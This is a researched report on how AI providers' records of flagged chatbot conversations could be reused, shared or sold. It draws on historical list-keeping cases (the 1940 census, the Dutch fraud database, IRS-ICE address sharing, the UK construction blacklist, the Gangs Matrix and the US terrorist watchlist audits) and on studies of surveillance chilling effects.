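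The effect on record-keeping depends on what the courts decide. If a provider is liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it can protect itself by scanning less and deleting sooner. If it is also liable for dangers it should have noticed, it has reason to scan more, link the accounts of returning users and keep old flags in case they later form a pattern. To show a court that its reviewers had been careful, it would also want to keep the conversations it chose not to report, which are the records most likely to describe harmless people.

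## How do such records come to be used for other purposes?

A provider that keeps flagged conversations to catch misuse or defend itself in court can later use them for purposes nobody planned. There is no public evidence that anyone has used an AI provider's flagged-query log for something unrelated to safety, but governments have repurposed census answers and tax records, and those cases show how it can happen.

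### Why repurposing is common

Most of the cost of a list goes into compiling it. As an illustration, suppose a government agency would have to spend $50 million to find out which residents had asked about explosives, and the information would be worth $1 million to it. The agency would have no financial reason to compile the list. But if an AI provider already held the list and could copy it for $10,000, the agency would have good reason to ask for it.

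People on a list can rarely object to a new use of it, because they often don't know they are listed and nobody asks for their consent again. The rules that protected them can also change, because legislatures amend laws, companies rewrite their policies, and new owners or governments have different aims. Keeping records longer allows more time for such changes. If the chance of one were 5% a year, it would be about 10% over two years and 30% over seven.

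Companies that owned earlier computing systems repeatedly found new uses for their profiles of users, as Yang, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) note in *PROMPTPET*, a paper on disguising prompts from chatbot providers.

A provider could reuse its log of flagged queries internally for a new purpose, share it with other companies or pass it to a buyer, or a government could obtain it. Privacy law and the provider's own policy are the main limits on internal reuse. Sharing requires a willing recipient, and a sale in bankruptcy requires a judge's approval. A government needs legal authority, such as a court order for disclosure, but it can also change the law.

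### Training on flagged chats

Anthropic can use flagged conversations for safety work even if the user hasn't agreed to model training. Its *Is my data used for model training?* lists a flag as a separate reason for using a chat, including to train models for the company's Safeguards team.

Anthropic's descriptions leave some doubt about whether it trains only safety models on flagged chats. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic could use flagged chats to improve its abuse detection, but not to improve the models themselves. Anthropic's notice on model training lists flagged prompts and responses among its training data, alongside chats from users who opted in. Anthropic also promises there not to use personal data from its training data to contact people or build profiles of them. That promise doesn't cover the enforcement records, in which Anthropic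 has to link violations to accounts to ban people.

Training a misuse detector on flagged chats is close to the original purpose of the log, and it could help people who mean no harm. For example, a classifier might flag a toxicologist's question because it mentions a poison. If a reviewer marks the question as harmless and the provider trains the classifier on that correction, the next toxicologist is less likely to be flagged. Anthropic made a similar argument about ordinary chats when it told users that sharing theirs would make its detection systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations", according to *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Flagged chats should be more useful for this than ordinary ones, because they include the borderline cases that the classifier got wrong.

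If a provider trains a new classifier on flagged conversations without checking the flags, the new classifier will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. Training requires only the text and an accurate label, so it doesn't justify keeping the user's name. It is also a weak reason to keep most flagged text for two years, since a provider could train on a conversation within weeks. Engineers may, however, want to keep some old attacks to test new classifiers.

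Deleting a record may not fully undo this kind of reuse. When users withdraw permission to train on their ordinary chats, Anthropic stops using those chats in future training, but they remain part of models it has already trained. The same is probably true of a safety classifier trained on a flagged conversation.

### Sharing between AI companies

AI companies share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the pilot's participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

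The agreement limits recipients to nine categories of use for the information, all related to safety and security, such as testing models and improving safeguards. One category includes "threat actor profiling", and companies may share details of potential threat actors. This could cover identifiable people, although the Forum does not say whether it does.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreak prompts. Some of those prompts may have come from users' flagged conversations, but a company can usually share a jailbreak without revealing who wrote it.

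No public evidence shows that AI companies share account-level flags or ban lists for dangerous queries. The Forum's descriptions of its work mention neither. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's statement that it bans accounts and, "where appropriate", shares "insights with partners". These insights could be general descriptions of a scam or lists of email addresses.

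The Forum's work is already expanding. It plans to include other AI developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor copies a model by training its own on the model's answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies have a commercial reason to prevent this as well as a safety one, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

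Technology companies share account-level information about child sexual exploitation through Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. A company that detects abuse can send the others a signal, such as an account or a web address, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. These signals contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions in 2025. Google and Meta joined Lantern at its launch in 2023, but that doesn't show that they contribute flags from their chatbots.

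Lantern is also an example of a sharing scheme that has gained recipients. After a pilot on financially motivated exploitation, it admitted three financial institutions in 2025 and opened to other eligible American ones, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review*. Banks can help trace people who sell abuse material, but a mistaken signal could now cause someone trouble with their bank as well as on a social network.

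If AI companies exchanged ban lists, they would also have to exchange corrections. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If it had sent every ban to the five other companies in the Forum's pilot, those reversals would have required 210,000 corrections. Any company that missed one could keep excluding a user whom Anthropic had cleared.

### What happened to 23andMe's data

A company's promises about data become less reliable when it runs out of money. 23andMe, which sold DNA tests, filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025, and the genetic data of about 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets. The customers had sent in saliva to learn about their ancestry or health, but the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer their data in a bankruptcy.

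Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction in May with a $256 million bid. After the bidding reopened, TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. More than two dozen states had sued to stop 23andMe from selling genetic data without each customer's consent, but a bankruptcy judge approved the sale in June.

TTAM promised to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The sale therefore changed who controlled the data without immediately giving it a new purpose. But customers had no say in who the buyer would be, so they were lucky to get one that made these promises. About 1.9 million of them had asked 23andMe to delete their data by early June.

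People whose queries had been flagged and logged would have less protection in such a sale. They could delete their ordinary chats beforehand, but the provider might keep the flagged ones. American bankruptcy law gives customers extra protection mainly when a company's privacy policy forbids transferring their data, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have allowed transfers in a sale or bankruptcy. The small companies behind many companion apps could easily go bankrupt, even if the largest providers never do.

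### The US census and Japanese Americans

The 1940 census collected information on every resident of the United States, including their race. The government needed the answers to distribute seats in Congress and produce statistics. The law prohibited the Census Bureau from revealing individuals' answers, and President Roosevelt had assured the public that answering could harm nobody.

Within days of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau was producing counts of Japanese Americans by area. In February 1942 Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from military zones. The army used the Bureau's figures, some for individual city blocks, to plan the removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The government held these people, most of them American citizens, in camps.

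These counts contained no names, so they did not break the confidentiality rule. But in March 1942 Congress suspended the rule through the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give other agencies individual census records for use in the war. In 2007 Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published evidence that the Bureau had used this power. In August 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury Department, which ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The known documents do not show that the army received names for the removals on the West Coast.

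The exception expired in 1947. Congress apologised for the incarceration in 1988 and granted each survivor $20,000. In 2000, the Bureau's director apologised for the Bureau's part in the removals.

The block counts show that removing names does not protect a group if the remaining data reveals where its members live. An AI provider that published or shared the number of flags by neighbourhood could expose a group in a similar way, even if nobody could identify individual users.

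### The Dutch fraud list

From 2013 to 2020 the Dutch tax authority kept a fraud-signalling database called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*). Staff used it to record signs of possible fraud and requests for information from other agencies, so that colleagues could decide which tax returns and benefit claims to check. It listed more than 270,000 people, many of whom had never committed fraud.

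Staff then used the list for much more than choosing what to check. They refused some people payment plans or help with restructuring their debts because they were on it. The tax authority also passed information from the database to other public bodies. The authority had adopted these uses itself, without approval from a court or legislature, and most of the people affected did not know they were on a list.

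The tax authority shut FSV down in February 2020 after press reports exposed it. The Dutch data protection regulator later concluded that the authority had no legal basis for the database and had not properly defined its purpose in advance. It also found that the authority had stored incorrect and outdated information, kept entries too long and failed to secure them properly. In April 2022 the regulator fined the authority €3.7 million, the largest fine it had imposed until then. The following month, the government acknowledged institutional racism at the authority.

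### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, collects addresses to administer taxes. It issues special taxpayer numbers to people without Social Security numbers, usually noncitizens, so that they can file returns. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax records under President Nixon, Congress barred the IRS from sharing such records with other agencies except under strict conditions, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026).

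One of those exceptions allows limited sharing for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries used it as the basis for an agreement to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In June, ICE asked for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289 in August.

The law requires an agency to submit a taxpayer's address as well as their name, partly so that the IRS can confirm it has the right person. But the IRS's automated process checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that might be a ZIP code. It accepted nonexistent codes such as 99999, and entries stating that the person had failed to provide an address, according to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).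 The process also missed some probable matches because of differences as small as a period after "AVE".

The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the addresses it released, or at most about 2,400, were for requests with incomplete or insufficient address information. A federal judge found about 42,695 unlawful disclosures, according to Fortune (2026). Her figure is much higher because it covers everyone the IRS had matched by taxpayer number without comparing addresses.

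The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in February 2026 to block the agreement itself. The court ruled that the tax code probably allows the IRS to share addresses after a proper request, even if the requesting agency wants only an address. According to Thomson Reuters, the government goes further and argues that the IRS must disclose the information if the request is valid.

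On 8 September the same appeals court upheld an order blocking the way the IRS had carried out the agreement. The IRS hadn't required ICE to supply a real address. It also hadn't restricted the data to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case, as the law requires. One ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. The judges warned that officials who deliberately disclose tax information unlawfully face "steep civil and criminal consequences", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

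A Massachusetts judge has separately barred ICE from viewing, copying or using the addresses it already has. The government appealed. At a hearing on 7 October, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reasoning could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

A court order first blocked further transfers in November 2025, three months after the IRS had handed over the first 47,000 addresses. By then the data was at an agency that still had unresolved problems from a 2023 IRS security review. Homeland Security has also tried to buy taxpayer numbers from private companies, which critics call a way around the court orders, according to TaxProf Blog (2026).

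Even the IRS struggles to track where its data goes, according to the title of another report, TIGTA's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026).

### How well do these cases fit an AI log?

The Dutch list is the closest match to a flagged-query log because it attached suspicions to named people, and staff could act on an entry without establishing whether it was true. An AI provider could make the same mistake if, for example, it used old flags to decide who may use a more capable model.

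The census and tax cases differ from AI records because the government already held the data, so sharing it only required one agency to persuade another or Congress to change a rule. An AI provider can refuse a government's request, challenge it in court and warn its users. It has a commercial reason to do so, because customers may leave if they think it works for the police. People can stop using a chatbot, whereas they must answer the census and file taxes. However, leaving doesn't erase the flags they already have.

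AI logs have less legal protection than census answers and tax records, which specific laws made confidential, with criminal penalties for officials who disclosed them. No comparable American law covers flagged queries as such. The main obstacle to a provider reusing them internally is often its own policy, which it can change. European users have more protection because data-protection law there generally requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts incompatible uses.

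A flagged-query log would also be a poor tool for some of the abuses people fear most, because it covers only subjects the provider forbids. A government looking for members of a religious minority would learn much more from ordinary chat history, and deleting flags early would not prevent that search if the provider still had the chats.

These cases are famous because something went wrong. Nobody has counted the sensitive lists that organisations kept for decades and used only as intended, so the precedents can't show how likely repurposing is. The legal protections also lasted for very different lengths of time. The post-Watergate tax law had been in place for almost 50 years when the IRS sent the addresses to ICE. Congress suspended the confidentiality of the 1940 census in less than two years, the period for which Anthropic may keep flagged text.

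## What does being on a list do to people?

A list can harm people in three ways. Someone may use it to decide against them, for example by refusing them a job. Other people may find out they are on it and think worse of them. And people who fear ending up on a list may stop asking questions or seeking help, even if nobody ever lists them.

The evidence on decisions and reputation comes mainly from lists unrelated to AI. Two British examples, a blacklist of construction workers and a police database of suspected gang members, show how the harm happens. The evidence on self-censorship includes some recent studies of chatbot users.

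### The construction blacklist

For about 15 years Ian Kerr ran the Consulting Association, a company that kept secret files on construction workers. More than 40 building firms used the files to vet job applicants without the applicants' knowledge. The firms paid £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each name they checked, according to Hunton's *ICO dawn raid uncovers covert database of construction workers*. One entry read "ex-shop steward, definite problems" and another "Irish ex-Army, bad egg". Many of the workers had joined a union or raised safety concerns, according to *Construction employment deny list* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

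The regulator raided the company in February 2009 and seized a database of 3,213 names (Hemmings, 2013, *Every Man a Capitalist*). The list was short, but firms constantly checked names against it. They paid Kerr's company £478,937 in just under three years, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*. Even if 43 firms had all paid the full subscription throughout, that would leave more than £100,000 for individual checks, enough for over 45,000 checks.

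A blacklisted electrician would stop getting work. Each rejection looked like bad luck, so he had no reason to suspect a list and no way to correct his entry. Steve Acheson, an electrician from near Manchester, told the Guardian that he reached the stage of thinking "should I bother?"

A court fined Kerr £5,000, about 1% of what the firms had paid him in those three years. His offence was failing to register the database, and the law then allowed no other penalty, according to Out-Law's *Builders' blacklist compiler fined £5,000 under DPA*. The government banned blacklists of trade unionists in 2010. In 2016, seven years after the raid, eight large contractors apologised in the High Court and settled with more than 700 workers. The union Unite obtained over £10 million for 256 of them, or about £40,000 each.

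Kerr compiled his files to keep people out of work, whereas AI providers keep theirs to prevent misuse. A closer equivalent would be a service that let employers check applicants against AI companies' bans, but nobody is known to offer one. Still, an AI log could share a problem with the entries about safety complaints in Kerr's files. A worker who reports dangerous scaffolding and a researcher who tests a chatbot's weapons filter are both doing something useful, but a short note can make either look like a troublemaker.

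### The Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing or suffering gang violence. Each of the 32 boroughs ran its own version, with names, birth dates, home addresses and notes on whether someone carried a knife or gun, according to SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018). The police rated each person's risk red, amber or green. They based the rating on arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media use, according to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*.

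Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the Matrix database held 3,806 people in October 2017, 78% of them black. About 64% had the lowest rating, green. About 40% had a score of zero, which meant that the police had no record linking them to violence in the previous two years.

People with a green rating on a gang database could still suffer for being listed. The police shared entries with councils, housing associations, job centres and schools, whose staff could treat anyone listed as a gang member. Amnesty described a family who received a letter threatening them with eviction unless their son left his gang, more than a year after he had died. Dutch tax officials made a similar mistake when they treated an entry on their fraud list as a reason to refuse people payment plans.

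In November 2018 the data protection regulator found that the Matrix had a valid purpose but seriously breached the law. The police had not distinguished victims from perpetrators and had shared too much information with others, according to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*. They lacked basic safeguards such as encryption and agreements with the organisations that received the data. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix, so removal did not always end the monitoring.

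The sharing also led to a leak. In January 2017 an employee of Newham council in east London emailed an unredacted version of the Matrix, with details of 203 people, to 44 recipients. Photographs of it later reached rival gangs through Snapchat. Some of the people named were victims of violence that year. The regulator could not show that the leak was the cause, but it fined the council £145,000.

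The police said the Matrix had "saved lives", according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. A review for London's mayor found that people tended to offend less after the police added them to it. This is some evidence of a benefit, but it is hard to interpret, because if the police add people when their offending is at its worst, many will offend less afterwards whether or not they are on a list.

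After the regulator's findings, the police removed 374 people from the Matrix. In November 2022 they settled a legal challenge that the human rights group Liberty had brought for Awate Suleiman, a musician. He had spent years trying to find out whether he was listed. The police accepted that the way they ran the Matrix had breached the right to private life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 low-risk people. They closed the Matrix in February 2024, more than five years after the regulator found it unlawful.

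Like the Matrix's ratings, AI providers' safety scores indicate degrees of suspicion. If a provider shared its flags, recipients might ignore a low score as easily as a landlord could ignore a green rating.

### Why American law offers little help

In Britain, the same data protection law applied to both Kerr's company and the police. Americans who want to challenge a list often have to rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that reputation alone is neither liberty nor property.

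In 1972, police chiefs in the Louisville area sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters". It included the name and photograph of Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested the year before but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. Davis kept his job, but his supervisor warned him not to get into such a situation again.

The Court ruled that Davis had no due-process claim. He would have needed to show that the government had also changed his legal rights or status, a requirement now known as stigma-plus. The Court contrasted his case with that of a woman whose police chief had posted notices forbidding shops to sell her alcohol. She had lost a right that other adults had, so she was entitled to a hearing.

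Whether someone on a government list has a right to a hearing therefore depends on what the list does. In *Humphries v. County of Los Angeles* (2009), a federal appeals court sided with a couple who remained on California's child-abuse index after judges had found the accusations untrue. They satisfied the test because state agencies had to consult the index before granting certain licences. Some courts have also accepted a ban on flying as a sufficient loss. But in *Siegert v. Gilley* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the claim of a psychologist who had lost work because of a hostile reference from his former supervisor at a government hospital. So a list can seriously damage someone's career without entitling them to a hearing.

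The stigma-plus rule doesn't cover a private company's log, because the Due Process Clause restricts only the government. Someone wrongly flagged by an AI provider could sue for breach of contract, but only under terms the provider wrote. A defamation claim would require the provider to have told someone else about the flag. If the provider reported the user and the police then put them on a government list, stigma-plus would apply to what the police did but not to the provider's own record.

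### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance of internet users. Researchers have used the date to test whether people avoid sensitive subjects when they learn that the government may be watching.

The legal scholar Jon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the subjects from a list of terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 people how sensitive they considered each subject, including whether they would delete their browsing history after reading about it.

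His method, called interrupted time series analysis, fits one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. In its standard form, the equation is:

views = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here t is the month, T is June 2013, and D is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the monthly trend, c is the immediate jump or drop, and d is the change in the trend. Measuring c separately from the trend prevents a steady decline that began before the leaks from looking like an effect of them.

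The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) reports that Penney found an immediate drop of more than 30% in traffic to the Wikipedia articles studied. Traffic fell more for subjects that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). Penney ran the same analysis on all Wikipedia articles to check whether traffic had fallen across the whole site.

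The study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones, but that shift would mostly affect the trend and is unlikely to explain a sudden drop. News events are a more serious concern. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which could have made the later drop look larger.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a much smaller effect on Google searches, a drop of about 5% for sensitive terms. They compared words from the same Homeland Security list with neutral and embarrassing ones. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reported that searches likely to interest the government decreased slightly in the United States but not in other countries, and called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". According to Priceonomics, users abroad cut back on personally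 sensitive searches such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not.

Penney lists several weaknesses of the Google study in *Chilling Effects*. It covered a short period, had no true control group and used figures that Google had rescaled to a 0–100 scale. Some users might also have made the same searches on another site. He also describes two studies that found less cause for concern. Sören Preibusch found that Bing users changed their behaviour after the leaks but that the changes "faded quickly". An experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little evidence that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform, though its participants may already have been unusually willing to conform.

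Together, the studies make a short-term effect likely, but its size is uncertain. They also concern government surveillance, which may frighten people more than a company's records do.

### What people hide when an answer can trigger a call

There is little direct evidence on how monitoring affects what people tell chatbots. The evidence that police referrals would silence users comes from studies of government surveillance, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge, and they call for surveys of chatbot users.

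Some small studies suggest that monitoring makes people cautious. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some of the women interviewed feared that a chatbot would flag their conversations about abortion or that the government would subpoena them. Users of AI companions in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) felt limited in what they could safely share, partly because moderators sometimes appeared in group chats without notice. But in *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, participants told an interviewing chatbot more personal information than they needed to. People can worry about privacy in general and still reveal a lot once they are absorbed in a conversation.

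The closest parallel to a flagging system comes from research on suicide. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) studied people who had recently thought about killing themselves. Participants answered short phone surveys three times a day for 30 days. If someone rated their active suicidal thoughts at three or more out of five, a researcher tried to call them within 12 hours, much as a chatbot's classifier brings in a human when a query passes a threshold.

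Of the 81 participants who recalled having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once. Among those who had considered doing so, the most common reason was to avoid a check-in call from the researchers. About half feared a visit from the emergency services, and about a third feared being forced into hospital. Yet the researchers had explained that survey answers alone would not bring the emergency services, and none of the 78 completed check-ins led to a police visit or a hospital admission.

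The study had no comparison group without the calls, so some people might have hidden their thoughts even without them. The calls also seem to have helped slightly. When participants were feeling more suicidal than usual, their next score, on a scale from 4 to 20, was 0.27 points lower if they had spoken to a researcher.

Studies of therapy and crisis lines describe similar fears. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a survey in which 70% of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly forced hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, volunteers said that people texting a helpline often ended the conversation when asked for a surname or address.

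People now tell chatbots some of the thoughts they keep from professionals. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI, selected by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone else. But 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant said that if she were hospitalized, nobody could look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's.

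The participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot they are thinking of suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues measured how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation, where zero meant no preference. The average was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with some, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people a handoff is meant to protect were the least interested in one. However, the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots because they fear a report, since everyone in it already used AI for support.

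### Is deterrence the point?

A provider could reply that it wants to deter people from asking dangerous questions. If users know that it keeps records and may call the police, some would-be attackers may not ask for help. Deterrence is a reasonable aim, and even a small chance of preventing a mass killing could justify some self-censorship.

But most of the people deterred are probably harmless, because attackers are rare, which is also why most flags for rare dangers are false. Suppose that a million people a year would ask a chatbot about explosives, that 100 of them are planning an attack, and that monitoring deters 5% of everyone. The 5% matches the drop in the Google study, and the other numbers are invented. Monitoring would deter five attackers and 49,995 other people. Even if it deterred all 100 attackers, it would still deter about 500 harmless people for each one.

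A curious reader who doesn't ask about dirty bombs because the query might be recorded loses very little. If an attacker gives up for the same reason, many lives may be spared. But a determined attacker can look elsewhere, for example by running an open-weight model on a private computer, where no provider keeps a log. Deterrence is therefore easiest to justify for weapons questions from people who are impulsive or have few alternatives.

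Deterring people from revealing suicidal thoughts works against the provider's aim, because people who hide these thoughts are harder to help. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, people whose answers were serious enough to trigger a call were generally more likely than the full sample to hide or understate their thoughts. Younger participants were also more likely to do so.

For violence, no study cited here measured whether the people deterred were dangerous. The known cases don't settle the question either. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second ChatGPT account even though OpenAI had banned her first one, and the woman arrested in Florida said she had treated Claude as a diary, so she may not have expected anyone to read what she wrote.

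AI providers could investigate this with Penney's method. Anthropic, for example, could compare how often users raised violence, suicide and other sensitive subjects before and after the Florida arrest became widely known in early October 2026. It would need only daily totals for each subject, not the conversations or users' names.

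## What do terrorist watchlists show about errors and removal?

Over about twenty years, auditors of the US terrorist watchlist have repeatedly found that agencies are slow to correct and remove entries. Like an AI provider's log of flagged queries, the watchlist records suspicion rather than guilt, and most people on it don't know they are there. No comparable audit of such a log is public.

### How the watchlist works

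The government created the list in 2004 by merging lists from separate agencies. In 2008 it covered about 400,000 people. By January 2025 it covered more than a million, including about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Those figures come from a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that oversees counterterrorism programmes.

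*Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, explains how people get on the list. The FBI and the intelligence agencies nominate them. Nominations for international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which stores the classified evidence in its own database. The FBI handles nominations for domestic terrorism. The FBI-run Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until 2025, makes the final decision.

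The usual test for adding someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion that they are engaging in terrorism, have done so or intend to. This requires specific facts, but less evidence than a search warrant, and no judge has to approve the listing. To be put on the no-fly list, a person must meet the further test of posing a threat of carrying out certain kinds of attack. The watchlist also includes some people who don't meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have some connection to a suspected terrorist, mainly for use in immigration and visa checks.

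Government lawyers told a court that the screening center turned down roughly 1% of the about 469,000 nominations agencies submitted in the 2013 fiscal year. The low rate could mean that agencies choose carefully or that the center's review is weak.

The center then sends copies to other agencies, which use them to screen travellers, visa applicants, gun buyers and people stopped by the police. Some foreign governments receive extracts too. In 2019 the government acknowledged that it had shared watchlist information with more than 1,400 private entities. The leaked no-fly list came from an airline's copy.

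When the FBI closes a terrorism investigation, its policy generally requires it to have the person removed from the watchlist. It can make an exception if, for example, the person has left the country and may still be a threat. People usually can't get removed by pointing out a mistake, because the government will neither confirm nor deny that they are listed. Officials argue that telling suspects they are listed would reveal how the government found them and help them avoid detection.

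The Oversight Board is one of the few outside bodies able to see how watchlisting works in practice. Its report, which recommended ways to improve the integrity of the list, came out on 23 January 2025. According to The Record, that was also the White House's deadline for three of the Board's members to resign. The Board needs at least three members to finalise recommendations or open new inquiries. By April 2026 it had only one, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

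### What the auditors tested

In 2007 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, audited the screening center. The database held 724,442 records, nearly five times as many as three years earlier, and was growing by more than 20,000 a month. One person can have several records, because each alias gets its own.

The auditors found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of the 105 records they tested. All 105 had already passed the center's routine quality checks, so this is not an error rate for the whole list, and records that nobody had checked may have been worse. In 35 records, identifying details differed between databases. Seven records had not reached every screening system that needed them, and five gave officers the wrong instructions. The auditors did not test whether the people listed were terrorists, so the 38% does not measure how many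 were innocent.

A more careful review worked much better. In July 2006 the center began checking every record on the no-fly list against new guidance on who belonged there. Six months later it decided to cut the list from 71,872 records to 34,230. It recommended moving 22,412 to the list for extra screening and concluded that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. The auditors tested only 15 records from this review and found virtually no errors. The size of the cut suggests that the center had been applying its own rules far too loosely.

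The list also caused trouble for people who were not on it. Between December 2003 and May 2007, border officers, police and others contacted the center about more than 99,000 possible matches. In 43% of these cases, the person was not the one on the list.

The inspector general next examined the FBI's watchlist nominations in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). The auditors sampled 216 terrorism investigations that field offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis had opened or closed between late 2005 and early 2008. The failures they found were too common to dismiss as isolated mistakes, though three offices can't represent the whole FBI.

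| What the FBI failed to do | How often |
|---|---|
| Nominate everyone its policy covered | 15% of investigations |
| Process a first nomination on time | 78% of nominations reviewed |
| Add new identifying details | 67% of cases that needed a change |
| Remove someone after closing the case | 8% of closed cases reviewed |
| Remove someone on time | 72% of closed cases reviewed |

The auditors also examined all 68,669 identities that came from the FBI. About 24,000 had no link to a current category of terrorism case. Many people in a sample of these had belonged on the list at first, but the FBI should have removed them when it closed the case. One had stayed on the list for nearly five years. A separate FBI division had no active process for removing the people it nominated, and many of its nominations included little or no reason for suspecting the person.

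Management of the watchlist did improve in some ways. The screening center set up an office for complaints in 2005 and increased its data-quality staff from 12 to 34 by 2007. The FBI made further changes between 2009 and 2012. The inspector general assessed them in a sixth audit, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's management of terrorist watchlist nominations* (2014), and credited the FBI with making the list more complete, accurate and current, according to Courthouse News.

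Removal was still slower than listing. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the FBI took about 44 days to add suspects referred by other agencies and about 78 days to remove people it had cleared. The inspector general blamed redundant and inefficient processes at headquarters. With delays like these, a list always includes some people who have been cleared. If an agency cleared 2,500 people a year (an invented figure) and each waited 78 days for removal, about 530 cleared people would be on the list at any time.

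### What the complaints reveal

Travellers who think the watchlist has caused them trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. Americans and permanent residents made roughly 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, according to GAO. Only 289 came from people who were on the list or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. Many of the others had been picked at random for extra screening or had some other problem.

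Of these people, 21 had never been on the list. The government removed 88 of the other 268, or about a third. It moved nine to a less restrictive part of the list and made no change for the remaining 171.

People who complain are not typical of everyone on the list, so we can't conclude that a third of the list is mistaken. The same problem arises with appeals against Anthropic's bans. Some removals also don't correct an error. For example, a person may have belonged on the list when the FBI added them but later cut ties with a suspect. Nor does a decision to keep someone listed prove that the suspicion is right, because reviewers may rely on the same secret evidence as before.

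The figures are therefore consistent with very different error rates. The 88 removals would be about 1.5% of the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list. If everyone else belonged there, the share who needed removing would be close to that. But if the people who never complained resembled those who did, about 2,000, or a third, would have qualified for removal.

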